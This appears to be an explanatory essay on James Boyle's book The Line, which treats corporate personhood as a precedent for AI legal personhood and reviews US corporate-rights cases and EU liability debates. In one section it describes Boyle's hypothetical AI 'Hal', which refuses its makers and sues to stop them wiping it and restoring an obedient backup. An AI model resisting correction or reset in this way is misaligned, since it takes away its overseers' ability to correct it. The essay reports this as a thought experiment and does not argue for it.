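# James Boyle on corporate personhood as a precedent for AI personhood

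## Two routes to legal personhood: empathy and efficiency

Corporate personhood means that the law treats a corporation as a person separate from its owners and managers. It allows a company to own a building, sign a lease, borrow money and go to court in its own name, and to continue existing when its shareholders change. None of this requires anyone to believe that a company thinks or feels. Some legal scholars have therefore looked to the corporation as a precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if the law can treat a business as a person because doing so is useful, it could perhaps treat a computer system the same way.

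James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, founded the university's Center for the Study of the Public Domain and formerly chaired Creative Commons, which offers free copyright licences. Much of his earlier writing deals with intellectual property. MIT Press published his book *The Line* (2024) as a free download under a Creative Commons licence. The title refers to the boundary between persons, who have moral and legal rights, and things, which persons may buy, sell or destroy. Boyle asks on which side of that boundary AI systems and genetically engineered human-animal hybrids will fall, and why. He explains in Duke Law's *James Boyle's new book The Line* that about five years into the work, he concluded that people looking at AI were just as likely to learn something about themselves as about AI.

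Much of the book is forecast rather than advocacy. In *Read An Excerpt From The Line*, the book's introduction, Boyle (2024) writes that he wants to understand both how people will discuss personhood and how they should. His comparison with corporations is mostly a claim about how they will discuss it.

### Legal persons and natural persons

In law, a human being is called a natural person. A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Boyle uses a chicken to illustrate what it means to lack this status. Its owner can sell it, eat it or dress it in "Napoleonic finery". If a legislature banned meat-eating on moral grounds, the owner could no longer eat the chicken, but nobody would conclude that this protection made it a legal person that could own property or vote.

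Human beings and legal persons have never been quite the same group. American law once treated enslaved people as property and has long treated corporations as persons. Some countries also give legal personhood to river systems, which the reviewer in Splice Today's *The Persona of AI* wishes Boyle had mentioned. The complaint is fair, because rivers are an example of legal persons with neither a mind nor a business behind them.

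Granting an entity legal personhood leaves open which rights come with it. A newborn baby can inherit a house but cannot vote. A corporation can make contracts and face criminal prosecution, but, as GeekWire notes in an article on the book, it cannot marry or run for office. In *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, an extract from the third chapter, Boyle (2024) insists that whether a being has any recognised legal status is a separate question from "what rights does that status bring with it?" Calling an AI a legal person might mean only that it could hold a bank account and answer a lawsuit, or it might mean much more. American courts later extended constitutional rights to corporations piecemeal, which is Boyle's main reason for thinking that a limited grant of personhood to AI may also expand.

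### The empathy route

Boyle expects the question of AI personhood to reach the public in two forms, which he calls "empathy and efficiency, or moral reasoning and administrative convenience". In the empathy route, people grant an entity legal personhood because it seems to have a mind or moral standing like their own.

Boyle's example is an emotional support bot that keeps someone's grandmother company with quirky replies, sometimes melancholy and sometimes funny. A relative who hears them day after day begins to wonder whether the bot is conscious, and then whether the family is treating it rightly. Sympathy alone can't answer these questions, so the relative has to rely on some view of what makes anyone a person, such as membership of the human species or the mental capacities that supposedly set humans apart. If the bot appears to meet that standard, the moral conclusion leads to a demand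 for legal personhood. Boyle likens this demand to that of the British abolitionists of the 1780s, whose seal showed a kneeling slave in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?"

Boyle knows that the sympathy may be a mistake. The book opens with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, was sentient. Boyle thinks Lemoine was entirely wrong, as were users who later suspected a mind behind ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict which words should come next. Boyle compares such a model with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which characters to hand out in reply to those he receives. People outside believe they are having a conversation,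 but the man understands none of it.

That verdict applies to particular machines, not to machines in general. Asked whether AI could become conscious, Boyle told GeekWire, "The current architecture is 'no,' but in the future, I think 'yes.'" Boyle (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an extract from the second chapter, writes that a machine able to do everything humans do would not automatically qualify, because he is looking for consciousness or other morally important capacities. Rainie (2025), in *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, reports three developments that Boyle told a conference audience might change minds. The first is a machine that learned what a chair is much as a child does, by falling over chairs and lifting them. The second is original work that overturns a whole field instead of drawing an insight from its existing literature. The third is AI systems that form communities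 and show moral concern for one another.

The obvious weakness of the empathy route is that companies can design machines to evoke empathy. Lee (2026), in *The Rise of Synthetic Entities*, a review of Boyle's book, argues that designers could tune a robot's face and voice to draw out compassion, in which case the compassion would reflect the design and would not be evidence of the robot's moral status. Boyle partly concedes this. He describes watching the film *Blade Runner* and finding that his judgement of its artificial humans changed each time the director showed one as a frightened child, a killer or a dancer. He still does not conclude that people should disregard sympathy, because he gives great weight to the times people have refused it to others, above all to slaves.

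### The efficiency route

On the efficiency route, lawmakers or courts grant legal personhood because it is useful, and they need no opinion on what, if anything, goes on inside the machine. Boyle's model is the corporation. "We did it because corporate personality was useful," he writes. People wanted companies to be able to make contracts, take out loans, and sue and be sued.

In one of Boyle's examples, a self-driving car goes off the road and the injured person needs somebody to sue. The owner was not driving, the manufacturer may blame the software, and the software company may blame the owner's maintenance. If the law treated the driving system as a person, the victim would have a single defendant, though the system would need property or insurance to pay damages. Boyle also imagines a "robotic Jeeves", an AI servant that makes its owner's contracts and pays the bills. It could do this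 more simply if the law recognized its signature as its own.

In 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, with a duty to make good any damage they caused. The idea met strong protest and went nowhere. Mady Delvaux, the member who presented the report, said that her committee had corporate personhood in mind and that robots "will never be humans". Burkhard Schafer, who teaches computational legal theory at Edinburgh, thought the wording was a mistake, because lawyers regard personhood as a tool of convenience while the public hears a claim that robots deserve recognition. The drafters had made their proposal on grounds of efficiency, but critics responded as if it were based on empathy. Boyle has some sympathy with the critics. He suggests they may have sensed that a convenient label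 can grow into something larger, and he thinks the history of the corporation supports them.

Boyle writes that "the answer, surely, is 'both'" to the question of whether AI personhood will come through empathy or efficiency. In interviews he has leaned slightly towards efficiency, telling GeekWire that the corporate path is "equally likely — maybe even more likely". That is a judgement about politics and commerce, and he does not estimate when it might happen. The efficiency route has one clear advantage as a forecast, because it requires neither a breakthrough in machine consciousness nor agreement about how to recognise one.

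The same person may also react differently to the two routes. In *Rights for Machines?*, a podcast episode (Grumbine, 2024), Boyle imagined a progressive listener. If she first hears about the grandmother's companion, she may see the next stage of the civil rights movement, but if the discussion starts with corporations and their constitutional rights, she may see a Trojan horse, another immortal and amoral entity claiming protections that individuals had fought for. Boyle said he wanted the discussion to happen before people had settled into fixed positions.

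### Three theories of the corporation

Even if usefulness explains why the law made corporations persons, it does not explain what kind of thing the law created, and lawyers have never agreed about that. In *Impersonal Personhood*, a note in the *Cornell Law Review*, Magee calls corporate personhood "baffling and elusive". Boyle's third chapter reviews three theories of what it is.

According to the legal fiction theory, a corporation exists only because the state says so and has only the powers the state gives it. The Supreme Court gave the best-known statement of this theory in 1819, when it described the corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". (Boyle credits the words to Justice Story, but Chief Justice Marshall wrote them.) On this theory, an AI would be a person only to the extent that a statute made it one, and a later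 statute could take the status away.

Supporters of the real entity theory reply that the law recognises corporations that already exist rather than creating them. An organisation can keep its policies and habits after every member of its board has changed, and it can reach decisions that no single member would have chosen, so it exists apart from its members. On this view, an AI with settled aims and conduct of its own would have some claim to recognition before any legislature had acted. This is closer to the empathy route than the other theories are, although it is based on organised agency rather than feeling. The argument is also incomplete, because showing that something exists does not show that it ought to have rights.

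The nexus of contracts theory treats the corporation as a set of agreements among shareholders, managers, employees, lenders and suppliers, and "person" as shorthand for the whole set. The theory belongs to the law and economics movement. In *Taking Personhood Seriously*, Raz counts the movement's early phase among the obstacles that the idea of legal personhood had to overcome. Applied to an AI, the theory would make "person" shorthand for the arrangements among the developer, the owner, the users and perhaps an insurer, and any right the AI held would have to serve one of those parties.

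Lee doubts that the comparison between companies and machines holds. He argues that human members operate a corporation, however fictional it may be, whereas an AI could be a "subjectless shell" that merely carries out the commands of capital. This objection seems to me weak against the legal fiction theory, under which a legislature may attach the label of person to whatever it likes. It is stronger against the nexus of contracts theory, which treats a corporation as shorthand for a set of contracts and so needs people to make them. Boyle does not choose between the theories. He points out that courts managed without choosing one, and that even if everybody accepted the same theory they would still disagree about which rights followed from it.

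### From Hal to the corporation

Boyle's essay *Endowed by Their Creator?* (2011), written for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, begins with two imaginary beings rather than with companies. Vanna is a genetically engineered sex doll with a woman's appearance and almost no brain activity. Hal, who also appears in *The Line*, is a computer-based intelligence. Its programmers built the hardware and set the basic rules, but they did not design the result, which came from neural networks competing and replicating over many generations.

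Hal's makers want it to pass for human in conversation. It does, and wins the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass for human. It then stops speaking to its makers, apart from a manifesto in which it calls its imitation of a human "one huge fake" and says it would rather work on factoring polynomials. It tells the FBI that it has been "kidnapped" and files for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges unlawful detention, citing the constitutional amendments that abolished slavery and promised equal protection. It wants a court order to stop its makers from wiping it and restarting from an obedient backup, and it wants the prize money held in trust.

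All of this belongs to the empathy route, which takes up most of the essay. Boyle asks whether a test could settle such a claim. He considers the Turing Test, which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its typed answers from a human's, and genetic membership of the human species, but neither satisfies him. He argues that people choose a test according to what they already value in a person, so a dispute about the test becomes the moral or religious dispute it was meant to resolve.

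Boyle showed a draft to a group of distinguished jurists, several of whom would have limited constitutional personhood to living human beings "born of a man and a woman". They wavered slightly when reminded that corporations do not meet this definition and that human clones would not either. Hal's pleas did not move them. Boyle recalls that most of the law professors and judges who read the essay called it thought-provoking but clearly regarded the subject as science fiction.

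Boyle's 2011 essay discusses corporations separately only on pages 17 and 18 of 19, and it uses them differently from the book. It focuses on how courts had given corporations some constitutional rights and withheld others without ever clearly explaining why, largely out of fear of what might follow if they refused. Boyle thought courts might muddle through with Hal in the same way. He suggested an intermediate status that would relate to full personhood as civil unions did to marriage. The essay does not yet mention self-driving cars or the need for a defendant, and it closes with an appeal for a moral sympathy "both generous and humble".

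Boyle came to the argument from convenience later. He told Grumbine that the project started with empathy, then moved to the corporate analogy, and finally to how AI would affect people's idea of themselves. By 2024 the two pages on corporations had become a chapter. Boyle now supposes that Hal might become a legal person "for practical and economic reasons", without moral sympathy, and that people would still argue over whether it could speak freely, lobby, donate to campaigns or one day vote.

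## How corporations gained constitutional rights

The US Constitution never mentions corporations, but over two centuries the Supreme Court has extended many of its protections to them, including free speech and the equal protection of the laws. It did so mostly in disputes about taxes, regulation and election spending. The cases support much of Boyle's warning that a status granted for convenience can expand. They also show that judges often reached their decisions by considering the people behind the corporation rather than the corporation as a person.

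### Dartmouth College and the "artificial being"

A royal charter of 1769 founded Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and put a board of trustees in charge. In 1816 the state legislature passed laws that renamed the college a university, enlarged the board and let state officials appoint the new members. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the former secretary, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal. The Supreme Court ruled for the trustees in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). It held that the charter was a contract and that the legislature could not rewrite it without the trustees' consent, because the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts.

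Chief Justice John Marshall wrote the opinion for the Court (Campbell, 1973). Justice Joseph Story wrote a separate opinion supporting the same result, which may explain why Boyle misattributes the "artificial being" passage.

Boyle quotes the passage because it captures how uncanny a corporation is, an immortal being made out of paper contracts. He adds that Marshall went on to reassure his audience that such a being would have no political rights, and that later fights over corporate speech and campaign donations proved Marshall wrong. This stretches what Marshall wrote, since the case did not involve corporate spending on elections. New Hampshire had argued that the college was a public institution and therefore subject to public control. Marshall answered that immortality gave a corporation no more "political power, or a political character" than it would give a human being, so incorporation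 had not turned the college into an arm of the state.

The decision also fits awkwardly with the idea that a corporation is merely a creature of law, since it protected a corporation from a legislature. But the Court based this protection on the contract, so the trustees did not need to show that the college was a person with rights like a human being's. Pollman argues in *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* that the Court's nineteenth-century rulings on corporate rights reinforced the features that had made the corporate form popular, such as its ability to lock in capital and outlast its members.

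Ten years before *Dartmouth*, Marshall had used another method in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). Georgia officials had seized silver from the bank's Savannah branch to collect a state tax, and the bank sued in federal court, which hears disputes between citizens of different states. Marshall wrote that a corporation "is certainly not a citizen", but he let the case go ahead because the bank's members were citizens and could exercise their own right to sue in its name. This is an early example of derived rights, which a corporation may assert only because they protect the people behind it.

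Adam Winkler, a UCLA law professor who has written a history of corporate rights, contrasts the bank's case with *Dred Scott* (1857) in *Why Corporations Always Win at the Supreme Court*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't. In *Dred Scott*, the Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens under the same provision that had let the bank into federal court.

### Conkling's claim and the Santa Clara case

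The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 after the Civil War, made everyone born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen. It forbade the states to abridge the "privileges or immunities" of citizens. It also forbade them to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process, or to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. The railroads' lawyers saw that these last two protections applied to every "person", a word the law had long used for companies.

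California's constitution of 1879 gave railroad corporations a reason to invoke the Fourteenth Amendment. It let most owners subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property but denied this to railroads. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay, and in 1882 its lawyer Roscoe Conkling argued the first of its cases, against San Mateo County, in the Supreme Court. Conkling, a former senator, had served on the congressional committee that drafted the amendment. He told the justices that the drafters had chosen the word "person" to include corporations, and he produced the committee's unpublished journal as evidence.

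The journal was genuine, but it doesn't record any such decision. Winkler (2018) writes in *We the Corporations* that Conkling's story "was not true", and *What Corporate Veil*, a review of the book, calls it a "fabrication". The Court never ruled on the San Mateo case. In the book, Winkler attributes this to a procedural mishap. On the podcast Capitalisn't, he said he suspected the justices had discovered that Conkling was lying, though he admitted that no record confirms this.

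The railroad was soon back in court in a case brought by another county, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). Later retellings have confused a remark, a judgment and a summary from the case. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he said.

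Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for a unanimous Court, then saw no need to reach the constitutional question and resolved the case on state-law grounds. The state board that valued the railroad had included its trackside fences, which only county officials could assess under California law. Nobody could separate the value of the fences from the total, so the whole assessment was invalid.

The Court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, nevertheless began his headnote, the summary printed above the opinion, by stating that the companies were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. A headnote has no legal force. Davis had written to Waite to check his note of the remark. Waite replied that it was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to mention it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question". The historian C. Peter Magrath published the exchange in his 1963 biography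 of Waite.

These letters rule out the popular story that Davis, the reporter, invented the doctrine. He made a remark look like a holding, but the justices believed what he reported. Luigi Zingales, a host of Capitalisn't, gave a version of the popular story when he said that the transcriber had "wrongly summarized the decision" and that everyone had cited the summary since. The subtitle of Harkins's *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act* includes the phrase "historical myth," which fits the common belief that Santa Clara decided the point after argument.

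Justice Stephen Field supplied the reasons for treating corporations as persons. As a judge in California in the San Mateo case, he had argued that people should not lose the Constitution's protection for their property by pooling it in a company. He repeated the argument for the Supreme Court in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), where he counted corporations as persons because they were "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose." The mining company still lost, because the Court upheld the fee that Pennsylvania charged it for keeping an office there. The justices had therefore announced their conclusion in 1886 and explained it in 1888, on the basis of the shareholders' rights. This fits Boyle's complaint that courts frequently find their justifications after making their decisions.

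### What the drafters had in mind

Conkling's story gave rise to what historians call the conspiracy theory of the Fourteenth Amendment, the suspicion that its drafters meant to protect business as well as, or even more than, the people freed from slavery. Scholars had dismissed the theory in recent decades, but Atkinson (2025), in *The Northern Man and His Corporations, the Southern Man and His Slaves*, finds that it had "a basis in fact". John Bingham, the amendment's main drafter, "undeniably had corporations in mind as well as Black Americans" when he included the privileges and immunities of citizenship.

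Atkinson's explanation starts with travel between states. Before the Civil War, several Southern states jailed free Black sailors whose ships called at their ports, and many states put special taxes or conditions on companies chartered elsewhere. The sailors and the companies both claimed that a citizen of one state carried certain rights into another. Atkinson argues that Bingham and others who thought corporations could be citizens saw the two claims as related and deserving of the same protection.

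Atkinson's evidence does not support Conkling's claim that the committee chose the word "person" for the sake of corporations, because it concerns a clause about citizens. Corporations got little from that clause. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), a dispute over a licence for an agent of New York insurance companies, the Court held that a corporation was not a citizen under the privileges and immunities clause of the original Constitution, and it later applied the same view to the Fourteenth Amendment. Corporations won their cases under equal protection and due process instead. Atkinson's finding does weaken the usual lesson of the story, that railroad lawyers took over a text nobody had connected with business.

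### Who used the amendment first

Boyle told Grumbine that corporations, rather than formerly enslaved people, were the "immediate beneficiaries" of the Equal Protection Clause. He said corporations brought most of the suits under the clause, while Black Americans brought few and lost most of them.

The figures usually quoted on this point come from a 1912 survey of the Supreme Court's Fourteenth Amendment cases by the lawyer Charles Wallace Collins. He found 312 cases that involved corporations and 28 that involved the rights of Black Americans, so Boyle is right about the number of cases. In the corporate cases, Winkler writes, the Court used the amendment to strike down numerous laws on how businesses were run, supervised and taxed.

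The claim that corporations were the amendment's immediate beneficiaries is harder to defend. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), six years before *Santa Clara*, the Court reversed a Black man's murder conviction under the equal protection clause because state law allowed only white men on juries. On the day it decided *Santa Clara*, it ruled in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* that San Francisco had denied equal protection to Chinese laundry owners. Collins's totals cover the whole amendment, including many due process claims, and count companies' losses as well as their wins. They reflect who could reach the Supreme Court, which in those years meant whoever could pay for lawyers, and don't establish that corporations benefited first.

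Justice Hugo Black argued in a lone 1938 dissent that the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment did not include corporations. Justice William O. Douglas made the same argument in 1949, with Black's support. The other justices kept the doctrine.

### Citizens United and political speech

The same Court that protected railroads from unequal taxes did not think companies had a right to take part in politics. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, and, as Winkler pointed out on Capitalisn't, courts of the period upheld limits on corporate election spending. The Court began to abandon that position in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped banks and other businesses from spending money to influence most referendums. Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the First Amendment protected this kind of speech,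 which let him avoid the question of whether corporations have the same free speech rights as human beings. He decided that the speech's value to the public did not depend on who was speaking.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a federal law violated the First Amendment by barring corporations and unions from using their general funds for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to show it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. The ruling let corporations spend as much as they liked on their own political messages, but they still could not give money directly to candidates.

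Piety writes in *Why Personhood Matters* that what angered the public most about *Citizens United* was the perception that it gave corporations the same rights as human beings. According to Winkler, Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion never calls corporations people, and nothing in it depends on that idea. Kennedy wrote instead that "associations of citizens" keep the right to speak that their members have, and that the public has an interest in hearing them. Justice John Paul Stevens addressed the nature of corporations in his dissent, writing that they "have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires".

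Kennedy's reasoning suits a small group formed to promote a cause, which is roughly what Citizens United was, but it fits a large public company badly. Winkler asks whether the associated citizens are the shareholders, the directors, the employees or some wider group. A company's shareholders will include both Republicans and Democrats, and managers don't ask them before spending company money on politics. Blair and Pollman, who trace derived rights back to the Court's first corporate cases, argue that treating a corporation as a group of associates was reasonable for most of the nineteenth century but became less so as the modern business corporation grew.

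Boyle cites Citizens United as evidence against the supposed promise in Dartmouth College, and Rainie reports his warning that digital entities able to sue and be sued could become "Citizens United on steroids". The outcome supports Boyle, but the Court based its reasoning on the rights of members and listeners, and relied little on the usefulness of corporate personhood.

### Hobby Lobby

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) is often paired with *Citizens United*, but the Court decided it under a statute rather than the Constitution. Rules under the Affordable Care Act required larger employers to include contraception in their staff health insurance. The Green family, which owns the Hobby Lobby craft store chain, objected to four of the methods on religious grounds. They relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which forbids the federal government to substantially burden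 "a person's exercise of religion" unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive means of achieving its aim.

The Court ruled for Hobby Lobby by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito first noted that a general federal law on the meaning of words in statutes defines "person" to include corporations unless the context shows otherwise. He then argued that the protection should extend to businesses because a corporation "is simply a form of organization used by human beings to achieve desired ends", and the purpose of giving it rights is to protect those human beings. He limited the decision to closely held companies, which have few owners. Because the Court decided the case under the statute, it did not rule on whether Hobby Lobby had a religious right under the First Amendment, and Congress could reverse the result by changing the law.

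*The Relevance of Personhood in Citizens United and Hobby Lobby* (2014) says that both majority opinions "asserted rather than argued" the personhood of corporations. This understates Alito's use of the statutory definition of "person" in *Hobby Lobby*, but that definition could not explain whose religion was at stake. A chain of shops has no faith of its own, so the ruling relied on the faith of its owners, the Greens. It is the clearest modern example of a corporate right derived from owners.

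Winkler objected that Hobby Lobby's owners, the Greens, kept the legal separation between themselves and the company when it protected them from liability, but dropped it when it blocked a religious exemption. If a customer slipped in one of their shops and sued them, he told Capitalisn't, they would be the first to say that the customer must sue the corporation. Zingales asked whether five devout owners shouldn't be free to close their shop on Sundays. Winkler agreed that they should, but said they needed no religious right to do so, since no law required them to open. He thought a refusal that cost employees their insurance cover was different, and recalled that in the civil rights era the Court had not let businesses discriminate by race based on their owners' freedom of association.

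### Boyle's verdict and Winkler's reply

Boyle does not want to abolish corporate personhood, and he told Grumbine that people on the left are often "loosey goosey" when they talk about it. He thinks it is efficient and useful to let a group form a company or a union, take risks together, and sue and be sued under one name. But he has doubts about giving corporations constitutional rights, because they "don't plausibly seem to be part of we the people" for whom the Constitution was written. A reviewer of *The Line* for the arts and science organisation Leonardo takes the same distinction from its chapter on corporations, finding the power to sue practical but thinking that beings that cannot die or feel pain perhaps should not have a right to free speech.

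Winkler shares the worry about corporate power but disagrees about its source. He said on Capitalisn't that, in his research, corporate personhood had "played only a minor role" in the growth of corporations' constitutional rights. Companies did best when judges treated them as groups of people and gave the group its members' rights. In the few cases where the Court treated a corporation as a separate person, it often limited the rights the corporation could claim.

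In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court denied corporations one constitutional protection and granted them another, depending on whether it emphasized the corporation's separateness or its members. A grand jury investigating the tobacco trust had ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies, to hand over its papers. Hale invoked the Fifth Amendment, under which nobody has to give evidence against himself in a criminal case. The Court held that this privilege was personal to him and did not cover the company, which was a separate being created by the state and open to inspection by it. But in the same opinion, the Court gave corporations some protection against unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, reasoning that a corporation is an association of individuals.

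Winkler therefore opposes the proposed constitutional amendment declaring that corporations are not people and have no constitutional rights. He says that the government could censor corporations such as *The New York Times* and CNN if they had no right to free speech, and that many churches are corporations too. He wants courts to treat companies as persons with the rights "appropriate for that type of person", as they already do with children and resident foreigners.

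His reply is more convincing as history than as a rule for future cases. Hale's company could not claim his privilege because it was legally separate from him, but a judge cannot use that separateness to decide which rights a company should have in its own name, and a believer in the real entity theory could cite it to argue for more. Still, his reply corrects the simplest version of Boyle's story, in which corporations gained other rights because they were first called "persons". In Deveaux, Pembina, Citizens United and Hobby Lobby, the argument that won or extended protection for companies depended at least partly on rights that human beings already had.

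## What the corporate precedent implies for AI

Boyle uses the corporate precedent to predict the arguments over AI. His prediction is still untested because, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI or other autonomous system has become a legal person.

### Three predictions

Boyle predicts that courts will rule on AI personhood without a settled theory of it. In the corporate cases, he writes, American law "muddled" through and often ignored contradictions in its own arguments. *Hale v. Henkel*, which took two views of the same company, supports this. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, opposes making AI a legal person today but has a similar view of how courts work. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed a century ago that courts and legislators managed "sometimes without any conception or theory at all".

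Boyle also predicts that agreement on an AI's status will not settle which rights it has. Two judges might both regard a corporation as a nexus of contracts. One could conclude that business contracts carry no political rights, and the other that the people who signed them retain their freedom of speech when they act through the corporation. They could disagree about an AI in the same way.

Finally, Boyle predicts that people will bring the fight over corporate rights into the debate about AI. He thinks this could split progressives. Like the listener he imagined on Grumbine's podcast, they may take different sides depending on whether they think first of civil rights or of corporate power.

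In his 2011 essay, Boyle had expected a similar strain over abortion. A liberal who sees history as a steady widening of rights might welcome extending them to Hal, the essay's imaginary AI. But if a machine can be a person, opponents of abortion will ask why a fetus cannot, and a liberal who cares most about abortion rights would hesitate to give them that argument. Religious conservatives might find the precedent useful to their cause but regard a manufactured person as heresy. By 2024 Boyle had moved corporate power to the centre of the dispute. The change makes this the least certain of his predictions, since it depends on which existing dispute is most heated when the first real case arrives.

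### An AI that exists only to be sued

Boyle lists the questions that lawmakers would face once they made an AI a legal person, and one question leads to another. Suppose a state legislature wants to help people hurt by self-driving cars, and passes a statute that makes each car's driving system a legal person solely so that victims can sue it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a similar proposal by Hadfield and Koh, that AI agents could "sue and be sued" in their own name.

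A victim who wins a lawsuit against an AI system must be able to collect damages, so the legislature has to let the system own money or hold an insurance policy. A legal status meant only to let the system be sued then also includes the right to own property and probably the right to make contracts.

If a crash costs more than the system owns, either the manufacturer pays the rest or the victim goes without. If the manufacturer pays, the system's personhood has given the victim little beyond a convenient defendant. If the manufacturer does not have to pay, it has limited liability, as shareholders do in a company.

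Boyle asks when a court should pierce the veil and hold the AI's creators responsible. Judges do this to a company's owners when they have used it for fraud or injustice, and a manufacturer that put $20,000 into a system capable of killing a busload of people would invite the same treatment. But a judge would also have to decide when to "attribute the actions of the AI to the AI alone". Company law gives little help with this, because a company acts only through people. A manufacturer could hardly blame the system if it sent out new software every week, but it would have a better argument if the system had kept learning for years after the sale.

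The system could then have constitutional claims over its money. The Fourteenth Amendment protects the property of any "person", and a state legislature does not have final authority over what "person" means. If the state taxed driving systems more heavily than ordinary taxi firms, the systems' lawyers could claim unequal treatment, as the Southern Pacific did over the tax treatment of its mortgages.

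Suppose the cars also carry paying passengers, and the driving systems keep part of the fares to cover future claims. After a few years without a serious crash, the systems have a surplus. Boyle asks whether an AI that owns property could spend it on "its own idiosyncratic goals or hobbies", whether it would have to seek profit, and whether it could reject the purpose its makers gave it. A driving system has no hobbies to spend the surplus on, so the practical question is who controls the money, and the manufacturer will want that control.

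Finally, the legislature considers a bill to double the insurance that driving systems must carry, and money from the surplus funds advertisements against it. The state objects that it created these persons to answer lawsuits, not to campaign. But banks and manufacturers also exist for limited commercial purposes, and the Supreme Court still struck down Massachusetts's limits on their political spending in *Bellotti*.

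The steps in this example are not equally likely. Property or insurance follows almost automatically, because suing a defendant with nothing is pointless, and some protection for the property follows soon after. Equal protection and political speech rights are less likely, because each would require a new decision by a court, in a case that somebody had a financial reason to bring. Voting rights are less likely still, since even corporations never obtained them. AI speech might also be protected without AI personhood. The think tank TechFreedom argued in 2026 that the First Amendment already protects AI output through the rights of listeners and developers.

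### Stopping halfway

Lawmakers might try to prevent this growth by creating a lesser status from the start. Boyle suggested such a status in 2011, comparing it to civil unions, and thought lawmakers might withhold full equivalence out of religious belief or political caution. He expected many people to find it unsatisfactory because it would create "second class citizens". The comparison now gives less reason to expect such a compromise to last, because in 2015 the Supreme Court opened marriage to same-sex couples throughout the United States and civil unions lost much of their purpose.

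By September 2025, Boyle was warning about the growth of AI's practical status. In his keynote he used the phrase "Citizens United on steroids," which Rainie explains as immortal and amoral super-actors. Boyle pointed out to his audience, many of them from universities, that the legal frameworks behind this danger also protect universities and nonprofits.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more confident in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that a limited status can stay limited. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for each kind of entity. One bundle they propose for AI is "sanctionability without suffrage", under which courts could punish an AI that had no vote.

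Their model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country behind a chain of shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Officials arrest the ship in port, and if the owner does not appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment.

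The ship is a better precedent than the corporation for an AI made a legal person only so that people can sue it. Courts have long heard cases against ships without ships gaining freedom of speech, probably because a ship owns nothing. Its owner holds the property, pays the taxes and disputes both in his own name. A railroad company held property itself, and its constitutional claims began with a tax on that property. If so, the risk in the driving-system example arises when the system gets its own bank account. The legislature could avoid this by letting victims seize the car and claim on an insurance policy that the manufacturer has to buy.

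### "Electronic persons" in the European Parliament

European politicians have already weighed legal personality for robots against insurance and compensation funds. Boyle writes that the 2016 proposal for "electronic persons" "ended up going nowhere". The EU never created such a status, but the phrase is misleading about the Parliament, which voted for the idea despite the protest.

The European Parliament adopted its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* in February 2017 with a weaker version of the draft's wording on "electronic persons". The draft had described them as having "specific rights and obligations", but the final version kept only the duty to make good any damage. It also placed the idea "in the long run". The Parliament did not enact a law but asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study the status as one of six possible solutions. It also insisted that, for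 the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

The other five options would have provided most of the promised benefits of personhood without making robots legal persons. They included compulsory insurance for certain robots, a compensation fund, and a public register where an injured person could use a robot's number to find the fund to claim from. Manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance could have had limited liability.

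The Commission then asked an Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies for advice. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the group's 2019 report found separate legal personality for autonomous systems unnecessary for liability purposes and pointed out that somebody would have to assign funds to them. In October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to adopt *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Parliament reasoned that the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. The law can hold the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable even when nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision.

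Fear of robot rights may well have turned politicians against AI personhood, and the removal of "rights" from the 2017 text suggests that it had some effect. But the reasons they gave in 2020 were practical, which is more awkward for Boyle than the protest was. His efficiency route assumes that lawmakers will adopt AI personhood because it is convenient, but the first legislature to consider it seriously decided that other arrangements were more convenient.

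### Rights with nobody behind them

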